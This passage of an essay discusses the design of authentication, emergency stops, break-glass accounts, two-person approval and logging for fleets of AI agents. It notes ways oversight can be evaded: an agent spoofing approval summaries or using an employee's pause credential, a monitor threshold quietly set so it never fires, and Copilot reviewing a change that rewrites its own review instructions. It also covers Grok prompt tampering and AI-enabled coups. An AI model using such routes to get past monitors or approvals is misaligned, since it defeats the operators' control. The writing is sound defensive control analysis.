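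Each time the agent acts, the authenticator signs a record of the action that includes two flags. `mb` means the action is within the mandate, and `ha` means a human approved this particular action. If `ha` is set, the record also includes the passkey signature over its hash. The service receiving the command checks the mandate, the agent's key and, where required, Maria's signature.

The flags would make clear what Maria's name means, which an ordinary delegation record leaves ambiguous. The log entry for a routine deployment would have only `mb`, and the entry for the new limit would have both flags. An investigator would then know whether to ask Maria about the limit itself or about the agent's mandate.

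A control system should still verify the signature behind `ha` rather than rely on the flag, because the authenticator may run on the same laptop as the agent, and Ganesan excludes attackers who have administrator rights there. An agent with those rights could also try to make the authenticator send a misleading summary to Maria's phone, so the fleet's own control system should generate the summary for control actions.

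Ganesan has not yet built a full version of this design, measured its performance or formally verified it, and says that user studies are needed to test whether people review the requests carefully.

### Understanding, coercion and borrowed devices

A signature can prove that the phone displayed "20 servers at a time" only if the app and operating system worked properly. It can't prove that Maria read the text, or remembered the failed release when she did. W3C's definition of consent includes reading and understanding a prompt, but a touch or fingerprint records only the gesture. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command that was displayed in full, so accurate text isn't enough either. A company could ask Maria to type the new limit instead of tapping "approve". That would at least require her to notice the number, though nobody in these studies tested whether it helps.

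The hash also covers only the command, not its consequences. Maria may understand that the limit will be 20 but have no way of knowing that those 20 servers handle all the company's payments. Whoever designs the record has to decide which consequences to include, and the cryptography will protect that description whether or not it is helpful.

The proof doesn't cover coercion. If someone threatens Maria until she scans her finger, her approval is still valid under the formal definition, because she received the request and agreed to it. Requiring a second operator in another place would make coercion harder. A company could also add a duress code like those used in burglar alarms, a code that appears to work normally but silently calls for help. Without such safeguards, the strong version could leave Maria worse off, because it makes a forced approval look voluntary and makes it harder for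 her to disown.

Breckenridge and colleagues say that only a biometric check on every approval would stop Maria from giving her enrolled device to someone else. The Android version of Countersign enforces this check, but the Ledger version requires only a physical press, so a colleague holding her unlocked wallet could approve commands as Maria. The wallet depends on less software than the phone, but the phone ties an approval more closely to a particular person.

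Even the phone may accept more than one person's fingerprint. If Maria's partner has added one to her phone, either of them can approve a command, and the attestation won't show which of them did. The company would have to control who can add fingerprints, perhaps by issuing phones for this purpose, and require a new enrolment whenever the stored fingerprints change. Breckenridge and colleagues also assume that an agent can't physically operate a device. An operator could build a machine to press the wallet's buttons, but she would have trouble claiming that the agent had pressed them without her knowledge.

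## Should stopping a system require a login?

A fresh login and a signature on a phone might take Maria half a minute. That delay hardly matters when she resumes the fleet, but it could matter a great deal when someone needs to stop it. Suppose a screen in the operations room shows Daniel at 03:25, five minutes after rollout-3 raised the limit to 50, that servers are failing. As a trainee, he is allowed to view the fleet but not command it. If each batch of updates takes a minute, the faulty release goes onto another 50 servers for every minute he spends trying to reach Maria.

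Safety engineers would give Daniel a button. Security engineers would ask who else could press it.

### Emergency stops on machines

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the international standard for emergency stops, requires a stop that a person can trigger with a single action. The stop must work at all times and override the machine's other functions. A login would add steps and prevent anyone without an account from using the stop.

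The person pressing the button also shouldn't have to think about what will happen next, so the designer has to make sure that stopping creates no new hazards. Some machines cut the power at once, while others slow down under power and then cut it. The fleet needs the second kind of stop, because killing the agents halfway through a batch could leave servers partly updated. If the pause command lets the agents finish or undo the current batch first, Daniel can press the button without knowing any of this.

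Two more of ISO's requirements also suit agents. The first is that a stop stays in force until someone deliberately resets it, and the reset must not restart the machine. A resume command that a script sends to the fleet during a pause should therefore fail instead of waiting in a queue. The second is that the stop must leave other protective functions, such as fire suppression, working. If the pause button also switched off the fleet's monitoring, an intruder or an agent that wanted to work unobserved would have a reason to use it.

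Even the safety engineer's standard doesn't support putting an emergency stop on every machine. It exempts those where a stop would not reduce the risk.

### Shared logins in control rooms

Control rooms in factories and power stations have faced this problem for decades, and many still use shared logins. In its 2023 guide to operational technology (computers that control physical processes), NIST warns that a password on the console of a critical process could be dangerous if it locks operators out or delays them during an emergency. Login requirements should not hamper emergency actions that people take on site.

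There are also practical reasons not to require a login. Many of these systems run continuously with operators always logged in, and an automatic logout imposed by the IT department can disrupt them. Some older systems allow only one group password for each level of access, and fingerprint readers work badly for people wearing gloves.

NIST accepts shared accounts where they are necessary, but expects better physical security, staff vetting and auditing to compensate. On site, a controlled door and a record of who went through it can replace individual logins. If four operators were in the room, the record narrows the source of a command to four people, which is often enough for an investigation. People connecting remotely, however, must identify themselves individually before they can use a shared account. For all but the lowest-impact systems, NIST also requires authentication of remote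 commands, because an unauthorised one could injure or kill someone.

The emergency exception to the login requirement therefore depends on the control room's locked door. Software agents often have no equivalent, since the operator may be at home and the servers may be in another country. A company that copies the control room's shared login without the locked door lacks the safeguard that made the shared login acceptable.

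### False stops and dangerous stops

Poland's railways show the disruption an open stop control can cause. Their radio system lets people halt trains remotely with an emergency signal. Over one weekend in August 2023, false signals stopped or delayed nearly 100 trains, according to Radio Poland's *False emergency signals stop trains across Poland* (2023). Reuters (2023) reported that another 25 trains were stopped the following Tuesday and that two men, one of them a serving police officer, had been arrested. *Remotely Stopping Polish Trains* (Schneier, 2023) quotes a remark that the signal's frequencies and tones are known and the equipment is cheap.

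Stopping was nevertheless the safe outcome. The company that runs the tracks said the false signals had not affected railway safety, according to TVN24's *Another series of train stoppages due to false alarms*. The company had an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because the signal had no effect on the equipment that controls traffic. The harm was delay, and a railway might reasonably accept some delay so that a driver who sees a blocked track can halt every train nearby. It could also have excluded most pranksters by making the radios authenticate themselves, which would not have slowed the driver down because stopping the trains would still have taken one button press.

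A stop command can also do physical damage. CISA's *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol (Update C)* (2025) warns that a radio link used on American trains authenticates brake commands too weakly. Someone nearby could forge a command that stops a train suddenly or makes its brakes fail. CISA knew of no case of this happening.

Halting some processes is dangerous even when everything works. For example, a chemical plant may rely on open valves to keep a reaction cool. NIST warns that returning valves to a closed position after a disruption can impair cooling, and a stop button that closed them would do the same. A saboteur could easily exploit a button that shut down the whole plant without a login. The plant could still have a button that anyone may press if it stops the feed of chemicals and leaves the cooling on.

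Maria's fleet is usually more like the trains, since pausing a release only delays it. But if attackers were exploiting a flaw while the agents were patching it, a pause would help the attackers. The company should either give urgent patching its own stop control, which only operators can use, or accept that a false stop could prolong an attack.

### Easy to stop, hard to resume

Setting different requirements for stopping and resuming would resolve most of the dispute. Anyone on site, or an automatic monitor, may pause the fleet, but only an authenticated operator may resume it, raise its limits or override its rules. Resuming has the stricter requirement because a mistaken resume can do damage before anyone investigates. A mistaken pause delays work, but the company can find out who paused the fleet and why while it is stopped.

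Whether an action should require a login depends on whether it moves the system towards or away from a safe state. At a chemical plant, turning on the cooling should be easy and turning it off should require a login, even though turning it off is the "stop" action.

Logins can also vary in strength. Maria's five-hour-old session is too old for a resume command but good enough for a pause. The company could also give every employee's laptop and phone a credential that lasts a week and can only pause the fleet. It would then know who issued most pauses, without slowing them down. For a few days after leaving, a dismissed employee might still be able to pause the fleet, which would be annoying but not dangerous.

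For Maria's fleet, the rules might look like this:

| Command | Required identity | Log entry |
|---|---|---|
| Pause, using the button in the operations room | None, but the room has a badge-controlled door | The button, the time and who had badged in; a name added afterwards |
| Pause, from a laptop or phone | Any employee's pause-only credential | The employee's identifier and device |
| Pause, by the monitor | The monitor's own service account, which can only pause | The rule and its version, the reading that triggered it, and the rule's author and reviewer |
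| Resume | The on-call operator, with a login less than five minutes old | The operator's identifier, login time and reason |
| Raise a limit | The on-call operator, with a signature for the exact change | The operator's identifier, the old and new limits, and the signature |
| Override a rule or switch off the monitor | Two operators, each with a signature | Both identifiers, the rule and when the override ends |
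| Shut down permanently | The on-call operator, with a fresh login | The operator's identifier and what the shutdown deleted |

Permanent shutdown should require a login because it destroys work in progress and may be hard to reverse. A control that works without a login should issue only reversible stops.

Agents don't appear in the first two rows, but enforcing this takes some care because an agent on an employee's laptop could use the pause-only credential under the employee's name. The consequences are mild if the agent can pause only the deployment fleet, but worse if it can also pause an agent that supervises others, so the company should not let this credential pause supervising agents.

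When Daniel presses the button at 03:25, the fleet pauses, and then a screen asks for his name. He will probably give it, unless the company tends to punish people for false alarms. If false stops become frequent, the company can withdraw the pause-only credentials without removing the button.

### When the identity provider is down

Whatever breaks a system may also break the login needed to stop it. On 4 October 2021, a command issued during routine maintenance disconnected all of Facebook's data centres from one another. Facebook (2021) explains that the failure also made its servers impossible to find on the internet, which broke many of the internal tools engineers would have used to investigate.

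The backup network was down as well, so Facebook sent engineers to the data centres in person. The buildings were hard to enter and the equipment was hard to modify, because Facebook had designed both to resist intruders. Communications of the ACM cites news reports that engineers could not get into the buildings, whereas Facebook said only that access took extra time. The outage began shortly before noon on the US east coast and lasted until the evening. Facebook didn't say how much of that time was due to its security measures, but it considered better daily security worth a slower recovery from a rare event.

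That judgement is reasonable for repairs and restarts. Facebook couldn't safely switch everything back on at once, because the surge in traffic might have caused new crashes and the jump in power use could have damaged electrical systems. The judgement is less convincing for a stop control, where the delay would let the damage continue.

Cloudflare acknowledges in *Code Orange* (2025) that its security systems also kept staff from tools they needed during two outages in late 2025, one lasting about two hours and ten minutes and the other about 25 minutes. In the first outage, customers had trouble logging in to Cloudflare's dashboard because the login page relied on a Cloudflare product that tells people from bots, and that product was down. Customers who were already logged in, or whose programs held service tokens, could still make changes. This is a point in favour of long-lived credentials,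 at least for commands that do little harm in the wrong hands.

Suppose Maria's identity provider fails at 02:40 while the fleet is paused. Her access token still works, but she can't complete the fresh login that resuming requires. The fleet stays paused, which is tolerable for an hour or two.

If the provider fails while the fleet is running, the button and the pause-only credentials should still work, but only if the company has kept them independent of the provider and of anything the fleet updates. A pause page that runs on one of the fleet's servers could disappear in the release that someone wants to stop.

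The company also has to decide what the agents should do in the meantime. Rollout-3 loses the power to change limits when its delegated token expires after five minutes, but agents with their own accounts could keep deploying. NIST describes three responses that can be programmed into industrial equipment: alert the operator and either do nothing, shut down safely, or keep the last setting. For the fleet, keeping the last setting is probably acceptable for a few minutes if the limit is 10 servers, but a safe shutdown would be wiser if it is 50.

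### Break-glass accounts

If an outage lasts until morning, the company may need to resume the fleet without a normal login, and a break-glass account makes that possible. Microsoft recommends at least two, in case one fails. Each should use a strong login method that differs from the administrators' usual one, such as a passkey if they normally use a phone app. The accounts shouldn't depend on another identity provider, and the company should exempt them from login policies that might block them in an emergency. It should keep their credentials in fireproof safes in separate places.

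ASD's *Enterprise users*, guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate, also calls for two accounts and treats them as a last resort.

Both sets of guidance advise against tying these accounts to individuals, which makes them shared accounts with full permissions, much like "ops-admin", but they are supervised differently. Microsoft tells companies to alert other administrators at every login, keep the records, and then review whether the use was a drill, an emergency or misuse. Reviewers can identify who used the account from the safe's sign-out sheet, the door records and a camera. This works when someone opens the safe a few times a year, but it would be hopeless for an account that eleven people used every night.

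Microsoft also offers a more accountable alternative, which gives each administrator their own emergency account. Administrators can use these accounts remotely, which matters if Maria is at home and the safe is in the office. This is the better choice for a small group of operators, although the company then has a larger number of powerful credentials to protect.

Microsoft's emergency accounts still log in through Entra ID, so they help when a company's phones, policies or separate identity provider fail, but not when Entra ID itself does. The control system for Maria's fleet therefore needs its own emergency credentials, such as two hardware keys that the company has registered directly with it. Those keys don't need full permissions. They could let an operator resume at 10 servers or restore the previous release, but not raise limits or edit rules.

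An emergency account that nobody has tested may not work. Microsoft recommends testing at least every 90 days and whenever relevant staff leave or change jobs. The test should confirm that someone can log in with the account and perform administrative tasks, that the alert goes off, and that the list of authorised people is up to date. If the credentials are kept in a safe, the company should also change the combination when someone who knows it leaves.

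Cloudflare found that its emergency routes had been open to only a handful of people and covered too few tools. By May 2026 it had built backup authorisation routes for 18 important services, and on 7 April it held a drill with more than 200 staff. Wider access makes it more likely that someone can act during an outage but also gives an attacker more people to deceive, and Cloudflare evidently decided that it had been too cautious.

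### Automatic shutdown

The monitoring rule paused the fleet automatically at 02:10. If it had only alerted Maria, and she had needed five minutes to wake up and log in, the agents could have updated another 50 servers at 10 a minute, or 250 at the later limit of 50 a minute.

Cloudflare uses the same approach for software releases and has extended it to configuration changes. Each team decides in advance which measurements will show that a release has failed and what should happen then. If a step fails, the system starts restoring the previous version without waiting for a person, and it can also page the team. According to Cloudflare, some teams set sensitive thresholds and accept the resulting false alarms.

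Requiring a personal login would prevent the monitor from pausing the fleet automatically. The monitor needs a service account that can only pause the fleet, so that someone who stole its key could cause nothing worse than delays. Restoring an old version is riskier than pausing, because the old software may not work with data that the new version has already changed. A company that automates both should use separate permissions and test restoring more thoroughly.

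The log should still lead to a person. An entry for 02:10 might read:

```
02:10  fleet paused by fleet-monitor
rule:        release-failure, version 6
reading:     4 of 10 servers failed their health check
threshold:   3 of 10
written_by:  24a9f1c7 (Maria)
reviewed_by: 7be03d55 (Priya)
```

The entry correctly records that Maria set the threshold, although she didn't pause the fleet herself and might have been asleep when it happened. Setting the threshold to 11 of 10 would disable the monitor without appearing to, so the threshold needs the same protection as the fleet's other rules.

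Daniel's button remains useful even with a good monitor. A release could pass every health check and still charge customers twice, and a person might notice that first. ISO likewise treats the emergency stop as a supplement to a machine's other safeguards, not a substitute for them.

### Measurements that would settle the dispute

Whether a particular stop control should be open depends on quantities that a company can measure. Let *e* be the number of real emergencies a year, *d* the average delay that a login adds in minutes, and *h* the cost of each minute of delay. Let *f* be the number of extra false stops a year that an open control allows, and *c* the cost of each one. An open control is cheaper if:

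*e* × *d* × *h* > *f* × *c*

Suppose the fleet has six emergencies a year, a login adds two minutes on average, each minute of delay costs $5,000 and a false stop costs $3,000. The delays then cost $60,000 a year, so the open control is cheaper if it causes fewer than 20 extra false stops a year. If the login adds only 20 seconds, the delays cost $10,000, and the open control is cheaper only if it causes three or fewer. These figures are invented, but they show that the choice depends heavily on *d*, the delay a login adds.

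An average login time can mislead because a few lockouts may account for most of it. For example, five logins of 24 seconds and one of ten minutes average two minutes. Drills should therefore take place at night, without warning, and sometimes with the identity provider switched off. Cloudflare reported how many people took part in its April drill but not how long they took to log in, the figure that would help other companies most.

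For *f*, a company should count only the false stops that a login would have prevented, such as pranks and sabotage by outsiders. A login wouldn't prevent an operator from misreading a graph and pausing the fleet by mistake, so those stops don't count. The Polish incidents show roughly how many trains outsiders can stop in a few days, but not how often the open signal prevented a collision. A railway would need both figures.

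Break-glass tests produce evidence slowly. A company that tests two accounts every quarter gets eight results a year. Even if all eight succeed, the true failure rate could be as high as 31%, since accounts that failed that often would still pass eight independent tests in a row about 5% of the time. Lowering that limit to 5% takes about 60 successes in a row, which would take one company more than seven years. Eight companies that pooled their results could reach that number in about a year.

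## Does a name in the log put responsibility and authority in the right place?

Suppose nobody disputes the log from Maria's night. She resumed the fleet at 02:47 with a recent login, and the agents then pushed a broken version to several hundred machines. If her dashboard showed one failing server when 41 were failing, most engineers would have resumed the fleet too, and much of the fault lies in the dashboard. Her managers may still be tempted to record the cause as operator error and close the case.

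### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people are blamed for failures they could do little to prevent. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the human operator nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failure and protect the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct reading of the water level, so the operators inferred it from the level in another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off emergency pumps that had started automatically, and more than a third of the core melted. Within two weeks, a newspaper blamed human error in a front-page headline.

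The operators did make the accident worse, and a log of their commands would have shown that accurately. It would not have shown that managers had known for weeks about the troublesome pipe where the accident began, because they didn't need to issue a command to keep the reactor running. A log of control actions will always contain more information about the people who acted last than about those who designed the controls or ignored a warning.

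Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, not legal liability. She chose the accidents to illustrate the idea, so they don't show how often it happens. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine, which gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer, and she points out that investigators had already spent months studying the causes when the accidents became public.

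Amazon's description of the Kiro outage as "user error" may be another crumple zone, since whoever set up the engineer's role had at least as much influence as the engineer over what the agent could delete. The description may be fair if the engineer set up that role or ignored a warning, but outsiders can't tell without the internal record.

### Records that can clear an operator

Supporters of named approval can reply that a detailed record is an operator's best defence. Another of Elish's cases partly supports this. Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board, after ice blocked its airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. One of the pilots raised the nose and the aircraft stalled. At the steepest angles the computer classed its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response,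 the warning started again.

That sequence, which a record of the pilots' control movements alone would have left out, makes their confusion much easier to understand. A good record makes a fair judgement possible but doesn't guarantee one. American news reports still concentrated on the pilots, and one didn't mention until its second half that Airbus had already begun replacing that type of sensor on other aircraft.

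For an approval, the record has to establish what the screen showed, how long the operator had to answer, and what else she could have done. If Maria approved an increase in the update limit at 03:19, a useful entry might read:

```
request:      b7d2, raise update limit from 10 to 20
displayed:    03:19:04, screen image saved
on screen:    1 server failing
monitor data: 41 servers failing at 03:18:50
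also waiting: 6 other requests
options:      approve, decline, set a lower number, pause fleet
deadline:     03:25, then decline
answer:       03:19:11, approve
```

If Maria's screen showed 1 failing server when the system had recorded 41, that difference would largely clear her. The log has to store both numbers, because a system can hold information that its operators never see. At Three Mile Island, the automatic controls received the water reading that the control room lacked. If Maria's screen had shown 41 failing servers, with no other requests waiting and almost six minutes left, her seven-second approval would look careless, and it would be reasonable to hold her partly responsible.

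The list of options can mislead too. A "decline" button is little use if operators who press it get a bad performance review for missing a deadline, so an investigator would have to find out how often operators decline and what happens to them afterwards. The company also has an interest in the outcome, so operators should be able to get a copy of their own records, and the team that built the dashboard should not be able to edit those records.

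### What named logs cost operators

A log detailed enough to clear Maria of blame also records how long she takes to make each decision. Her manager could use it to rank operators by speed, which would encourage the reflexive approvals that the company is trying to prevent. If the company keeps the log forever, a mistake from her first month could come up when she applies for a promotion ten years later.

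Logs that name operators also help attackers. Someone who steals one learns who can resume the fleet and which nights they work, and so whom to phone, bribe or threaten. The danger is greater for operators of systems that matter to a foreign government or a criminal group. A log of refusals could help a vindictive boss find the people who wouldn't carry out an improper order.

Pseudonymous identifiers reduce these risks. The provider's identifier for Maria, "24a9f1c7", already works as a pseudonym if the log leaves out her readable name and the company keeps the table linking the two in a separate system. The company can then set conditions for looking her up, such as a declared incident, a written reason and a notice to her afterwards. To enforce them, it could encrypt the table and split the key among the security team, the personnel department and a staff representative, so that opening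 it takes any two of them. It could also delete links after a fixed period unless an investigation is open.

An investigator can contact the operator urgently without first learning her name, because the system can forward a message to the person logged as "24a9f1c7".

Pseudonyms protect operators better from outsiders than from colleagues. Only one engineer was on call at 02:47, so anyone with the rota can work out who resumed the fleet. Changing the identifier every month would make it harder to profile Maria, but also harder to notice that one operator had approved most of the bad requests.

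### Valid logins and improper commands

A log can also name the right person without showing whether that person should have been able to give the command. Three changes to Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, illustrate this. All three seem to have involved Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a model ahead of any user's message. Editing these instructions is a control action that affects every conversation.

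In February 2025, users noticed an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said an employee had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation", as Fortune (2025) reported. xAI reversed the change after users complained.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, somebody changed the prompt again, and Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI called the change unauthorised and said whoever made it had circumvented its code review process. The company promised to publish its prompts, add checks so that employees couldn't change them without review, and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It didn't name anyone or explain how the change got past review.

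xAI evidently knew who had made the February change, so better authentication would have added little. The company needed software that refused any change to the prompt until a colleague had approved it. Publishing the prompts provides a further check, since it was users, and not xAI's staff, who first pointed out the February instruction.

Neither measure would have affected a change that Musk himself wanted. According to the public radio station WUSF (2025), when Grok called misinformation and disinformation the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and the answer changed to low fertility rates. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* summarises a wider test in which reporters put 41 political questions to Grok under successive versions of its prompt. They found that xAI had repeatedly adjusted Grok towards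 conservative positions, sometimes after Musk complained.

Musk ran the company, so nobody had to get around any controls. A log of such a change might show an engineer's genuine login and a colleague's valid approval, but not the person who wanted it. Boards, regulators and customers should decide whether an owner should be able to change a chatbot's political answers overnight. An identity provider can only enforce their decision.

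### Misuse by the people in charge

The same problem becomes far more serious if the system can do more than answer questions. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as weapons development and cyber attacks. Even dictators have always needed soldiers, officials and workers to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. A leader who replaced them with AI systems loyal to one person would no longer need their consent.

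Strong authentication doesn't prevent a head of state from using AI to seize power, and it could even help. Military drones might correctly verify that an order came from the head of state, reject every forged order to stop, and then carry out a coup.

Davidson and colleagues therefore consider senior insiders the biggest security threat within AI projects, and want protections that hold even against top executives. They suggest requiring several people's permission to use models without safeguards and giving different teams control of different stages of development. They also suggest that large groups of autonomous weapons should act only on orders several people have approved, with more approvals for larger changes in strategy. They would train AI systems to obey the law and, where possible, to follow only orders that fit the official purpose of the institution using them, so that the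 systems check what an order says as well as who sent it.

They concede that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections on the way to seizing power, though not all of them without help. They make no claim about how many leaders would attempt a coup. Their argument about what such a leader could do is still enough to justify limiting executives' permissions, even if very few would abuse them.

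Most companies will face a milder version. Suppose Maria's chief executive phones and tells her to switch off the fleet's monitoring before an auditor arrives. If she does it, the log names only her. An "instructed by" field would help, provided the executive had to confirm it from his own account. Maria also needs to be able to refuse, and the executive shouldn't be able to replace her on the list of operators with someone who will comply. Changes to that list could require approval from someone he can't dismiss, such as a board member.

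### Two-person control

Two-person control, in which two authorised people must approve a command, protects against a careless operator, a dishonest one and a stolen login. The EU AI Act applies the idea to biometric matches, but for a fleet of agents it best suits commands that loosen oversight, such as overriding a rule or switching off a monitor.

Each operator signs the exact change on their own device, as Maria signed the new limit on her phone, and the control system waits for both signatures. The operators should not share a device, because an agent or intruder who controlled it could interfere with both approvals.

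The system also has to establish that the two signatures come from two people, which takes more than comparing usernames.

| How one person could count as two | How to prevent it |
|---|---|
| Maria approves twice from one account | Compare the issuer and subject of both logins |
| Maria has an ordinary account and an administrator account | Match both to personnel records and count each employee once |
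| Maria registers two keys on one phone | Enrol devices in person and record which device holds each key, since attestation may show only the model |
| Maria approves a request from an agent acting for her | Find the agent's delegator and reject that person's approval |
| Maria adds an invented operator | Require two other people to add an operator, and a day's wait before the new account can approve anything |
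| Maria borrows a colleague's unlocked device | Require a fingerprint or face scan for every approval |

Even with all these checks, Maria could still count as two people if a colleague's phone also accepted her fingerprint.

GitHub, a website where developers store and review code, applies the rule against self-approval to its coding agent, Copilot. The agent submits its work as a pull request, a proposed change that others can review. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, if a project requires approvals, approval from the developer who asked for the change doesn't count, so another reviewer has to approve it. Otherwise a developer could get around the review rule by having the agent write the code. GitHub can identify the developer because it records the agent as the author of each change and the person who assigned the work as co-author.

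That rule excludes the requester but may not guarantee a second person. Since September 2026, administrators have been able to let an approval from Copilot's automated reviewer count towards the required number, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). The option is off by default, and administrators can restrict it to certain files. A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended automatic reviews to changes written by bots, including its own coding agent. Earlier guidance required a human to review and merge the agent's work, but the current documentation doesn't specify whether the reviewer's approval counts when Copilot also wrote the change. If that approval counts, the developer who requested the change could be the only person involved.

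A company that uses this option should at least exclude control actions, including changes to agents' limits and monitoring rules, and the files that contain the reviewer's own instructions. GitHub says Copilot reads these files from the version under review, so a proposed change can alter the instructions for reviewing it.

### Approvers who make the same mistakes

A second approver helps most when the two make different mistakes. Let *p* be the chance that one approver misses a harmful request, and let *ρ* be the correlation between their misses, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if both always miss the same requests. If both have the same *p*, the chance that both miss a request is:

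*p*² + *ρ* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

Suppose each approver misses 20% of harmful requests. One approver working alone would let through 20 in every 100. With two:

| Correlation between their misses | Harmful requests approved, per 100 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 12 |
| 1 | 20 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second approver stops 8 of the 20 requests that the first would have let through, instead of the 16 they would stop if their errors were independent. Two operators looking at the same faulty dashboard could easily make errors this correlated, and so could two AI reviewers built on the same model. People are probably also less careful when they know a trusted colleague has already approved a request. The company can reduce the correlation by hiding each person's answer from the other and giving them different sources of information. For example, Maria could see the dashboard while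 her colleague sees the servers' raw error counts.

Requiring two independent approvers doesn't help much if both are inattentive. Anthropic's testers missed about 86% of dangerous commands, and two independent approvers who each missed that many would still let through about 75%.

For deliberate misuse, it also matters who chooses the second approver. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that one person could write malicious code and an accomplice approve it. Suppose a dishonest operator has ten eligible colleagues and each has an independent 5% chance of going along with the scheme. The chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the system picks the approver at random, the chance of getting a willing one falls to 5%. The real advantage is smaller, because an operator who asks around for an accomplice may get reported. Random selection adds little work when several people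 are on duty, though at 02:47 it may mean waking someone up.

### Testing whether a name improves decisions

To test whether naming operators makes them more careful, a company could randomly assign them to review requests under a shared account, a pseudonym or their own name, and plant harmful requests among the real ones. If operators using shared accounts caught 13.6% of the harmful requests, as Anthropic's testers did, the experiment would need about 530 people in each group, with one planted request per person, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 20% under named accounts. Few companies have that many operators, so most would have to pool results with other companies or plant more requests per person.

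The test should also count refusals of harmless requests. If named operators catch more harmful requests but also refuse many more harmless ones, they may only be protecting themselves. The company could then tell some of them that the log also records what their screen showed and how long they had to decide, and see whether they refuse fewer harmless requests.

The company could more easily test whether names distort the investigation afterwards. It could give two groups of reviewers the same incident file, with the operator's name removed from one group's copy, and compare their recommendations. If reviewers who see the name recommend retraining the operator more often and fixing the dashboard less often, seeing the name is shifting blame from the design to the operator. In that case, the company could still record every name but withhold it from reviewers until they have written down the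 causes.
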